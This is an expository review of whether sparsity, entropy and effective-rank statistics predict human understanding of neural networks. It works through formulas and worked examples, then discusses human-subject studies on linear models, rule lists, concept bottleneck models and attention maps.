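# Do Sparsity, Entropy and Effective Rank Predict Whether People Understand a Neural Network?

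## What the statistics measure, and what understanding would mean

Interpretability research studies how neural networks turn inputs into outputs, and tries to describe the process in terms a person can follow. A large network contains billions of numbers, so researchers often use summary statistics to judge their progress. Many of these statistics measure compactness, meaning how few of the network's parts are active, how strongly the activity concentrates in a few of them, or how many dimensions it occupies. They take little computation, require no human subjects, and can serve as training targets. Researchers usually assume that people will understand a more compact network better. Whether they do depends on people as well as networks, so answering the question requires exact definitions of the statistics and an account of what it would mean to understand a network.

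### Weights, activations and features

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a grid of numbers called weights, and usually passes the result through a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. Activations change with every image or token (a word or piece of a word), while weights stay fixed once training ends. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each token also has a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which the layers read from and write to.

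*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which one neuron fires only for the color red and another only for a dog snout. Some real neurons come close to this, but many others, especially in language models, respond to several unrelated things. The paper therefore distinguishes neurons from features, which are properties of the input that the model represents. On this account, a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, which may combine many neurons.

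A layer with *n* neurons can have at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can have grows exponentially with *n*. A model can therefore store more features than it has neurons. This is called superposition, and it causes some interference between the features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) shows by counting that when features outnumber neurons, they cannot each have their own neuron, so neurons must respond to several of them.

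Elhage and colleagues produced the effect by training a small network to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposites. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighboring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each neighbor. Rare features seldom occur together, so this overlap seldom causes errors. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) maps the same toy model by the number of features it represents. The features can all be perpendicular until they outnumber the dimensions of the hidden layer, after which some have to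 overlap.

Elhage and colleagues conjecture that real networks are noisy, compressed simulations of much larger networks with few active units and few connections. This is one reason to expect sparser networks to be easier to understand. If the conjecture is right, undoing the compression should reveal units that each represent one thing. One way to try this is to train a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites the model's activations as combinations of a few entries from a large dictionary. Another is to train the original model with so few nonzero weights that little mixing of features is possible.

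The inference has two weak points. First, superposition occurs in the toy model because the features are sparse in the data, so sparsity in the data leads the model to mix features together in its representation. Second, Elhage and colleagues decline to define features as properties that humans can understand. They point out that a model that predicts how proteins fold might represent a chemical structure for which nobody yet has a concept. Even if a method recovered a model's features perfectly, a reader might not understand some of them.

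### Three things that can be sparse

Weight sparsity means that most entries in the weight matrices are zero, so each neuron has few connections. Activation sparsity means that most neurons or features are inactive on any given input. Circuit sparsity means that most features have no influence on most other features, so the circuit behind a behavior (the subset of parts sufficient to reproduce it) has few links to trace. A model can have one kind of sparsity without the others. For example, a feature that fires on one token in a thousand may still feed into every feature in the next layer, and a model with sparse activations may have no zero weights.

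In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) imposed much stronger sparsity on weights than on activations. In their sparsest models, about 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero, compared with about 1 in 4 activations. If the neurons and residual channels of such a model count as its features, weight sparsity also makes its circuits sparse, because a zero weight removes a connection between features. Gao and colleagues use circuit size as their main measure of interpretability, but call it only a proxy.

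### The formulas

Let *x* be a list of *n* numbers, for instance the activations of one layer on one token. The simplest statistic is L0, the count of nonzero entries:

$$\|x\|_0 = \#\{i : x_i \neq 0\}$$

Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, object that L0 counts a tiny nonzero entry the same as a huge one, so a little noise makes it useless. Counting only entries above a threshold helps, but the result then depends heavily on the threshold. L0 remains usable in neural networks because a ReLU, or a rule that keeps only the largest few activations, produces exact zeros.

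Hoyer sparsity compares two ways of measuring the size of the list, the sum of absolute values (the L1 norm) and the square root of the sum of squares (the L2 norm):

$$\text{Hoyer}(x) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \|x\|_1 / \|x\|_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

According to *DeepHoyer* (2019), the Hoyer score is 1 when a single entry is nonzero and 0 when all entries are equal, and it doesn't change when the list is multiplied by a constant. For (4, 1, 1, 0) the score is 0.59. Moving one unit from the largest entry to the second gives (3, 2, 1, 0) and lowers the score to 0.40, while L0 stays at 3. The score comes from Hoyer's *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* (2004), whose conclusion already makes the assumption at issue here, describing the resulting decompositions as easy to interpret *because* they are sparse. *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods*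 (2026) also uses the score but remarks that it arguably measures skewness.

Entropy treats the list as shares of a total. With $p_i = |x_i| / \sum_j |x_j|$,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

which is 0 when one entry holds everything and $\log n$ when all entries are equal. Some researchers take shares of the squared values instead, which gives the largest entries more weight. The exponential of *H* reads as a number of entries in real use.

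The remaining statistics describe a matrix, such as a table of activations with one row per input. Any matrix has a set of singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots \geq 0$, which measure how far it stretches along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, and it has L0's defect: a minute disturbance can change it. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, replaced the count with an entropy:

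$$\text{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

The participation ratio and the stable rank both use squared singular values. When each column of the table has its average subtracted, those squares are proportional to the variances along each direction, which are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix.

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_k \sigma_k^2\big)^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^4}, \qquad \text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

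All three lie between 1 and the rank, and all three equal the rank when the nonzero singular values are the same size.

### One matrix, several answers

A matrix with 4, 1, 1 and 0 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has those four numbers as its singular values. They sum to 6, so the nonzero shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, the entropy is about 0.87, and the effective rank is about 2.38. The nonzero squares are 16, 1 and 1, which sum to 18, and using their shares instead gives an effective rank of about 1.53. The participation ratio is 324/258, or about 1.26, and the stable rank is 18/16, or 1.125. The last column of the table gives the results for the matrix without the row and column that contain the 4.

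| Statistic | Singular values 4, 1, 1, 0 | After deleting the 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 3 | 2 |
| Effective rank (singular values) | 2.38 | 2 |
| Effective rank (squared values) | 1.53 | 2 |
| Participation ratio | 1.26 | 2 |
| Stable rank | 1.13 | 2 |

The values in the middle column differ because the formulas give different weight to the small directions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) likewise notes that when a covariance spectrum has a long tail, the entropy formula is more sensitive to the tail than the participation ratio is.

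Deleting the 4, the matrix's dominant part, lowers the rank and Roy and Vetterli's effective rank but raises all the other statistics. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (Ipsen and Saibaba, 2024) shows more generally that the stable rank can increase when a row or column is removed. Whether pruning appears to raise or lower a network's dimensionality may therefore depend on the formula used.

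Papers use the term "effective rank" inconsistently. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO* (Gan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) cites Roy and Vetterli for effective rank but computes it from covariance eigenvalues, which gives 1.53 on this matrix. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) uses the term for the participation ratio, which is 1.26. Ipsen and Saibaba note that some authors use it for the stable rank, which is 1.13. The term can therefore refer to four different numbers for one small matrix, and researchers also disagree about whether a low value is good.

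### Rotation

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the activation vector is (1, 0), which has a Hoyer sparsity of 1. Rotating the vector by 45 degrees gives roughly (0.71, 0.71), which has a Hoyer sparsity of 0. The rotation loses no information, since the opposite rotation restores the original vector. Sparsity therefore depends on the axes used to describe the activations as well as on the activations themselves. Applying the same rotation to every row of a data set, however, leaves the singular values unchanged, and so also the rank, effective rank, participation ratio and stable rank. Because rotation doesn't affect these measures, they carry no information about which directions have a meaning.

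Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested this rotation on a 256-unit layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, trained here to recognize places. For each unit, they compared the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5% with the areas labeled with each concept in a large image collection. The concepts included objects, parts, textures and colors, and a texture label covered the whole image. A unit counted as a detector for a concept when the overlap (shared area divided by combined area) exceeded 0.04. Randomly rotating the whole layer reduced the number of distinct concepts with a detector by 80%. The rotated layer classified exactly as well as the original, because the next layer could undo the rotation. Every statistic built from singular values was also unchanged, so none of them could have revealed the loss of detectors.

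The neuron axes are special only where something in the network makes them so. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes features more likely to line up with neurons, and Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) repeated the rotation on ResNet-50, a later image classifier, and interpretable units again disappeared. In a version of ResNet-50 without the ReLU at the measured point, rotation did not reduce their number. In ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no activation function there, rotation increased it. Both models had far fewer interpretable units to begin with. In layers like these, sparsity is measured along axes that the architecture does not favor.

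### Ways of testing understanding

Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) describes a strict standard called simulatability, which requires that a person be able to take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation to the prediction. This is the best argument for sparsity as a proxy, since fewer nonzero weights leave fewer steps. But Lipton observes that a large enough linear model, rule list or decision tree also fails this standard, and may be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also describes decomposability, which requires each part of the model to have an intuitive explanation. Even a small model can fail this second standard. In his example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity.

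Nobody can step through a billion-parameter model by hand, so in practice simulatability has come to mean predicting the output from an explanation. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that no standard protocol exists for measuring this. Its survey used multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, whereas an earlier study measured how far participants' numerical guesses fell from the true value.

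*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations by how close they come to real use. Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with the people who would use it, on their real task. For example, it might measure whether doctors catch more errors when making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation also uses real people but simplifies the task. They might predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or work out what change to the input would alter the prediction. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal measure as a proxy for explanation quality. Every compactness statistic belongs in this last category. So does the method in which a language model describes a feature and the description is scored on how well it predicts where the feature fires on new text. This method takes meaning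 into account, which a sparsity count does not, but it still needs to be checked against people.

Studies of single features use smaller tasks. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes recognizing where a feature fires from describing in words what it represents. The study tests recognition by asking people to click on a new image. A person might be able to do either task without being able to do the other.

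Colin and colleagues also found a flaw in the older method, in which people see images that strongly activate a unit and images that barely do, then pick which of two new images activates it. They replaced the strongly activating images with moderately activating ones that carried almost no information. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but people scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on the vision transformer ViT-B/32, presumably by elimination. ResNet-50 had led the original comparison, 83% to 80%, but ViT-B/32 leads once each model's baseline is subtracted, by about 26 points to 23. People's confidence is no substitute for testing them, since the model whose features they described most confidently ranked near the bottom on both tasks.

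### Faithfulness

An explanation can be easy to follow and wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They argue that human judgment can measure only plausibility, because someone who could see whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation.

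Performing well with an explanation does not show that someone understands the model either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. A test that asks people to predict the model's output, including its mistakes, is harder to pass this way, but people can still predict correctly while being wrong about the mechanism.

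Evidence for faithfulness has to come from intervening on the model. Gao and colleagues, for instance, freeze everything outside a proposed circuit at its average value and check that the behavior remains, then remove the circuit and check that the behavior breaks. A circuit that passes on one set of inputs may still fail on others. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, because explanations simplify, so they call for reporting degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. Shortening an explanation can make it less faithful, because any part left out may have mattered for some inputs.

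### What a valid proxy must do

Doshi-Velez and Kim say researchers can report greater sparsity as progress only if human experiments have already shown that sparsity is the right thing to increase. Those experiments would have to establish three things.

Within a single model, a statistic that predicts understanding should rank features or neurons in the same order as people's performance on them. If people describe a network's sparser features more accurately than its denser ones, sparsity is useful for choosing which parts of that network to examine.

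A statistic that predicts understanding should also do so across models, and success within one model does not guarantee this. Repeating the list (1, 0) to make (1, 0, 1, 0) lowers its Hoyer sparsity from 1 to 0.59, so layers of different widths are not directly comparable. Of the fifteen measures Hurley and Rickard examined, only the Gini index, borrowed from the study of wealth inequality, met all six of their criteria, which include being unchanged by such repetition. A statistic's relationship to an outcome can also differ between models. Gan and colleagues, who studied capability and not human understanding, trained a web-browsing agent by reinforcement learning. At 4 billion parameters, the effective rank of its late layers rose where the agent improved and fell where a moderate learning rate damaged it. At 8 billion, this relationship broke down. Even in the smaller model, a higher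 learning rate reduced success to zero while the rank stayed at or above its starting level.

Finally, the statistic should keep tracking understanding after someone has optimized for it. Lipton gives the example of credit scores, which borrowers can raise by requesting higher credit limits and spending no more than before, without becoming any more able to repay. Compactness statistics can be gamed in similar ways. In a ReLU network, halving one layer's outputs and doubling the next layer's weights halves the L1 norm of the first layer's activations without changing the network's output. Hoyer sparsity ignores scale, so this doesn't affect it, but other changes can. If 100 neurons each have an activation of 1, the score is 0. Raising one of them to a constant 1,000 increases the score to 0.99, even though the other 99 are exactly as active as before. Subtracting averages before computing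 a participation ratio or stable rank removes the constant, but those statistics also fall toward 1 if that neuron fluctuates at random with a large enough variance. A training run that rewards compactness can produce any of these changes, so the human experiments have to be repeated on the optimized model.

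## Small models shown to people

Experiments on people are easiest to run with models small enough to show in full. Researchers can change the number of inputs or rules, hold the rest fixed, and measure how well people do. These models are far simpler than a language model, but compactness has a good chance of helping because a person can follow the whole calculation.

### Two inputs or eight

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 online workers estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The smaller of their two models used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area. It added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000. The larger model kept those values and added weights for six more inputs, such as the maintenance fee and the distance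 to the subway.

Some participants saw the model's weights and others saw only its output. With two models, this made four groups of about 250 people in the first experiment, and a fifth group worked without a model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. The two models were almost equally accurate, and their prices, rounded to the nearest $100,000, were the same for all but one of the apartments. Differences between the groups therefore came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

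After ten practice apartments, participants worked through twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the sale price. The error in the first guess measures simulatability. People who could see the two-input model's weights made the smallest errors by a clear margin, as the researchers had expected. People who could see the eight-input model's weights made the largest, and did worse than people who saw no weights. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same results. Using fewer inputs made a model's output easier to predict, especially when people could see the weights.

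Being able to predict the model did not lead people to use it more sensibly. On ordinary apartments, the model's prices were more accurate on average than the participants' own, so people would have done better by following it. Those who saw the two-input model's weights followed it no more closely than those who saw only the eight-input model's output. The researchers chose a sample size that would give an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference, so they could have missed a smaller one.

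The third experiment measured reliance in another way. A further 1,000 people estimated every price before they knew a model was involved, and again after seeing its prediction. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are a person's first and second estimates and $m$ is the model's prediction, the weight of advice is

$$\frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and revises that estimate to $900,000 has a weight of 0.5. Again, the researchers found no significant difference between the visible two-input model and the hidden eight-input one.

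### Catching the model's mistakes

The last two apartments in the first experiment had odd layouts that the models overpriced. The researchers invented the more extreme one, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The bathrooms alone added $1,050,000 to the predicted price, bringing it to about $1.5 million. The researchers judged how well participants caught the mistake by how far the participants' estimates were from the model's prediction. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* adds in its final version that someone could correct the price without understanding why the model was wrong.

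People who saw the model's weights stayed closer to its inflated price than people who did not, although the researchers had expected visible weights to help. Those who saw the two-input model's weights gave an average estimate of $1.48 million. The second experiment produced the same pattern. For the less extreme apartment, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the weights made no significant difference to how far people's estimates were from the model's, but people who saw them ended up further from the real sale price.

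The number of inputs mattered less than whether people could see the weights. It had no detectable effect on responses to the three-bathroom apartment in the first experiment. The effect was statistically significant in the next two experiments, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw no strong effect overall and dropped the eight-input model from the fourth.

In the third experiment, people who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the mistake. The researchers proposed two causes that could explain all three results. One is anchoring, in which a number already in view influences a later estimate. In the first two experiments, the final screen still showed each person's guess at the model's prediction. People who could see the two-input model's weights were good at predicting its output, so they may have been looking at a high number. People who could not see the weights had guessed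 too low, and seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout. In the third experiment, the screen showed each person's own first estimate instead. The other proposed cause is information overload, meaning that people busy with the weights may not have noticed anything strange about the apartment.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested this account by removing the step in which people guessed the model's prediction, since that guess was the suspected anchor. Half the participants also saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the model's weights again stayed closer to the inflated prices, so anchoring on an earlier guess cannot be the whole explanation. With the message, the researchers found no significant difference between visible and hidden weights on either of the two odd apartments.

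This fits the overload account but does not prove it. The researchers did not measure attention, and two weights and a constant are not much to take in. The message also included a request to consider the odd layout, which people may have taken as an instruction to adjust the price. Alternatively, people may find a price more credible when they can follow the sum that produced it.

The participants were also pricing apartments, and nobody had asked them to look for faults in the model. The researchers had looked for faults, and the visible weights helped them see how much the model added to the price for each bathroom. They designed the three-bathroom apartment to exploit this. An auditor's position is closer to the researchers' than to the participants'. The results also come only from laypeople and one kind of linear model. Participants with the two-input model could see six facts that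 it ignored, which may have made it look crude.

### Length, new concepts and operations

A model can be large in several ways, and some may make it harder to understand than others. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, compared three of them in decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. The rules said which foods or medicines suited various fictional aliens, so participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked a proposed one, or decided whether changing one fact about the alien would affect whether the proposal was right.

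The researchers varied the length of the rule list, the number of new concepts and the number of times the relevant terms recurred. A new concept was a combination of conditions, such as "windy and cold, or snowing", that could appear in several rules. Among people who answered correctly, each extra rule added about one second to the response time, each extra term in a rule's output about two, and each new concept about six. Repeating terms had no significant effect, although designers of decision sets often try to reduce such overlap.

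A count of rules would therefore miss much of what slows people down. However, the gap between rules and concepts is partly due to the experiments' design. Participants needed every concept to reach the answer but could skip many of the rules, as Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) explain in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, a fuller account of the same experiments.

The researchers also varied whether they named a concept and defined it on a separate line or wrote out its conditions in full wherever it appeared. People took about 8 seconds longer with named concepts in the food version and 13 seconds longer in the medical one, although the researchers had expected names to help by shortening the rules. Lage and colleagues suggest that the extra lines may have made the list harder to scan, and that familiar concepts might give a different result. Shortening a description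 with new vocabulary therefore doesn't necessarily make it faster to read.

None of the three kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they had told people to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules slowed them down instead of causing errors. They also recruited 900 people but analyzed only 367, mainly because so many failed the practice questions. This may have contributed to the result, since those who remained could already handle this kind of logic.

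Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, kept a much larger share of their participants (930 of 1,000) and found many more errors. They counted the operations a computer needs to run a model on a particular input, as a proxy for the work a person would have to do. The count can differ between inputs to the same model, so the size of a decision tree does not determine it. In their example, a tree needs 17 operations for an input that reaches its answer after five branches and 32 for one that takes ten.

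Each participant worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a yes-or-no answer) and a very small neural network. Worksheets led them through the arithmetic for the last two. They then said what the answer would be if one input changed slightly, without a worksheet for redoing the calculation. Someone guessing would get each question right 50% of the time and both right about 25% of the time.

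| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

People could follow the steps of the neural network's calculation well enough to do better than chance. But when they had to say what a small change to the input would do, their accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

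People took longer as the number of operations rose, on both the original and the changed input, and some spent more than half an hour on a neural network. The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Decision trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as the operation count rose. The logistic regressions and neural networks covered narrower ranges that did not overlap, so the study cannot separate the effect of size from that of model type. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations, but the only models of that size in the study were neural networks.

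### Longer rules can be more convincing

In both of these studies people needed more time for larger models, and in Lage and colleagues' study they also rated longer rule lists as harder to use. However, in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz (2018) found no sign of a strong preference for simple rules when people judged how plausible a rule was as the explanation of a prediction. In some domains they had a weak preference for longer rules.

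Fürnkranz relates this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a combination of facts to be more likely than one of those facts alone. Suppose one rule classifies a mushroom as poisonous if it smells foul, and another does so only if it smells foul and has a dark cap. The second rule covers no more mushrooms than the first and may be no more reliable, but a reader may take the dark cap as another reason to believe the mushroom is poisonous.

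The preference was weak and appeared only in some domains, so it does not show that longer explanations are generally better. It is consistent with the timing results, since a person can find a rule slower to apply but more convincing. Researchers who ask people which explanation they find convincing may therefore get a different ranking from those who test how well people can use each one.

### Short lists of the wrong concepts

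A short explanation can also be wrong about the input. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, studied this in concept bottleneck models, which score an image on a list of named concepts, such as "red bill" or "white belly", and then choose a category from the scores. Sparsity here means the share of concepts that are inactive for a given image, so high sparsity leaves a reader with a short list to check. However, a model can learn to use the "red bill" score as a signal for a species whose bill is not red, in which case it may classify the image correctly even though its explanation includes a concept that the image doesn't show.

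Panousis and Marcos therefore also measured precision, the share of active concepts that human annotators had marked as present in the image. They combined sparsity *S*, precision *P* and classification accuracy *A* in a harmonic mean, which is low whenever any one of the three is low:

$$\text{Clarity} = \frac{3}{1/S + 1/P + 1/A}$$

Two of their bird classifiers have almost the same sparsity but differ widely in precision. Both choose among 312 concepts. One takes its concept scores from CLIP, a general-purpose model that matches images with text, and the other from a predictor trained on the annotators' labels. The CLIP model's sparsity is 0.974, or about eight active concepts per image, and the other's is 0.966, or about eleven. Their precision is 0.175 and 0.538, their accuracy 69% and 77%, and their Clarity 0.37 and 0.72, respectively. A researcher going by sparsity alone would slightly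 prefer the CLIP model, even though most of the concepts it lists are wrong.

Sparsity was more informative within a single model. Panousis and Marcos took a standard concept bottleneck model and raised the threshold for counting a concept as active from 0.5 to 0.9. Sparsity rose from 0.94 to 0.99 and precision from 0.65 to 0.88, but accuracy fell from 62% to 15% because too few concepts remained to tell the species apart.

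Fifty participants each saw 30 images drawn from the outputs of eight models, with a list of the active concepts and how much each one counted for or against the model's answer. They rated whether the model had classified each image correctly, from "almost sure it's wrong" (−2) to "almost sure it's right" (+2). A model's trust score was its average rating. Across the eight models, trust correlated at 0.97 with Clarity, 0.94 with precision and 0.63 with sparsity, though the correlation with sparsity was not statistically significant.

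These figures support the claim that people respond to whether the concepts make sense. They are weaker evidence for preferring Clarity to precision alone, because eight models are too few to separate correlations of 0.97 and 0.94. The models also fell into two groups. Those trained on the annotators' labels had an average trust score of 0.79, and those that relied on CLIP averaged −0.03. Any statistic that separates the two groups would correlate strongly with trust. Leaving sparsity out of the Clarity formula did not change Clarity's correlation with trust.

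Participants had to say whether the model was right, but the trust score records how often they believed it, whether or not they were correct to do so. Trust correlated negatively with the models' accuracy (−0.47), though with eight models this could easily be chance. The study therefore doesn't show whether a precise, sparse list helps people notice a wrong classification. The apartment experiments came closer to testing that. In those experiments, people could predict the small visible model best but were no better at correcting its mistakes.

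## Concentrated attention and attribution maps

The models in those experiments were small, or described their inputs with a limited set of named concepts. To explain a larger network, researchers often show people a map of the input instead, with a score for how much each word or pixel mattered to the prediction. Some maps come from attention, a mechanism inside the model. In the text classifiers discussed below, one part of the network turns each word into an internal state, a list of numbers $h_i$. Attention gives each state a weight $\alpha_i$, with the weights summing to 1, and passes the weighted average on to the layer that makes the prediction:

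$$c = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i$$

Other maps come from attribution methods, which also work on models without attention. Some calculate how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly (the gradient). Others cover parts of an image in turn and record how the output changes.

A map with most of its weight on one word looks like a clear explanation because the reader has only one thing to take in. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls diffuse attention patterns difficult to interpret and audit. *Smaller is Better* (2025), a paper on vision systems for vehicles, scores image maps with the Gini index and treats sparser ones as easier for people to understand. It describes needing no human validation as an advantage of such formal scores.

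### The entropy score

*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) defines the complexity of a map as its entropy, calculated from the absolute values of the scores with natural logarithms. For the review "The film was truly dreadful", a focused map might give "dreadful" 0.90 of the total, "truly" 0.04 and the other three words 0.02 each. Its complexity is 0.46, the same as an even spread over about 1.6 words. A map that spreads the total evenly over all five words, giving each 0.20, has a complexity of 1.61.

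Moving the 0.90 from "dreadful" to "the" would leave the score at 0.46. Bhatt and colleagues give a similar example, in which one method's map of two inputs is (−1, 0) and another's is (0, 1). Both maps have the lowest possible complexity, 0, although they pick out different inputs. Their average has the highest possible complexity, about 0.69. Bhatt and colleagues therefore treat faithfulness as a separate criterion, which they test by resetting some inputs to a neutral value and checking whether the output changes in line with those inputs' scores.

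They justify the complexity score by people's limited capacity to process information. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that the score is convenient to compute but may not match how people think of complexity. In images, a mismatch may arise partly because entropy ignores layout, so a hundred scattered pixels score the same as a solid patch of a hundred. Compactness scores also differ from one another. In *DocXEval* (2026), which compares explanation methods for models that read documents, the rankings from three such scores correlate at only about 0.54 to 0.66.

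### Making attention sparser

Attention normally uses the softmax function, which turns raw scores into weights that are never exactly zero. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) replaced softmax with sparsemax, which picks the list of nonnegative numbers summing to 1 that is closest to the raw scores. For raw scores of 1.2, 0.8 and 0, softmax gives weights of about 0.51, 0.34 and 0.15, while sparsemax gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

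They trained two kinds of classifier, a BiLSTM and a small transformer, on movie reviews (IMDb), single sentences from reviews (SST) and newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball (20News). A BiLSTM reads a text in both directions and carries information from word to word. They measured a word's influence by the gradient of the output with respect to that word. They compared the ranking of words by influence with the ranking by attention, and did the same for the internal states. The table gives the average agreement as Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones.

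| Model and data | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax | States, softmax | States, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, IMDb | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| BiLSTM, 20News | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| BiLSTM, SST | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Transformer, IMDb | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, 20News | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

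Sparser attention weights usually matched the influence of the internal states more closely. This is partly automatic because a state with a weight of exactly zero adds nothing to the average. Agreement between attention and the influence of the words themselves fell in four of six cases, barely changed in one and rose in one. When Meister and colleagues instead measured influence by deleting each word, the changes in agreement were small and went in both directions.

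Attention to the state at a word may not show how much that word influenced the prediction, because each state mixes information from many words. In "The film was truly dreadful", a BiLSTM can carry information about "dreadful" back to the state at "film". The model could then put all its attention on the state at "film" while its prediction depended on "dreadful". Meister and colleagues measured how evenly the words of a text influenced each state, on a scale from 0 (one word only) to 1 (all words equally). The averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.93.

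They suggest that sparse attention may even increase the mixing, but their numbers don't support this well. With sparsemax, the averages were slightly lower in five of the six comparisons. They also write that words' influence on the output became more evenly spread as attention became sparser, but the negative correlations they report imply the opposite. They acknowledge a contrary result by Treviso and Martins (2020), who found that sparse attention made their own measure more useful for explaining decisions. It is safer to conclude that sparse attention did not reliably identify the influential words.

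*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) shows that a model can give little attention to the words it relies on. The researchers gave reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in the positive ones and "a" in the negative ones, so that only the articles could reveal the label. The model classified over 97% of reviews correctly, so it must have used the articles. But the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 8.6% of the attention.

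### Whether attention explains anything

Jain and Wallace (2019) had already argued against attention maps in *Attention is not Explanation*. They found that attention agrees only weakly with gradients and with the effects of deleting words, although those two measures agree well with each other. They could also often replace a trained model's attention weights with very different ones and get almost the same prediction. They did this by shuffling the weights at random and by searching, for each text, for the weights that differed most from the originals while leaving the prediction nearly unchanged. They reasoned that if many maps fit the same prediction, the original map is not a reliable account of why the model made it.

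In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted Jain and Wallace's first finding but disputed the conclusion drawn from the second. A model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, and Jain and Wallace had not shown that any trained model would produce the substitute weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation doesn't have to be the only one possible. An IMDb review averages 179 tokens and the prediction is a single number, so many sets of weights could produce the same prediction, but the trained model still uses a particular set.

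They then tested whether attention was necessary by making all the weights equal. On two sets of news texts, one of them 20News, the F1 score (an accuracy measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms) fell by less than one point. Equal weights have the highest possible entropy, so maximizing attention entropy barely affected performance on these tasks. This also makes 20News a poor test of sparse attention. IMDb is a somewhat better test, since the score there fell from 0.902 to 0.879. On IMDb, sparsemax lowered the agreement between attention and words in both of Meister and colleagues' models.

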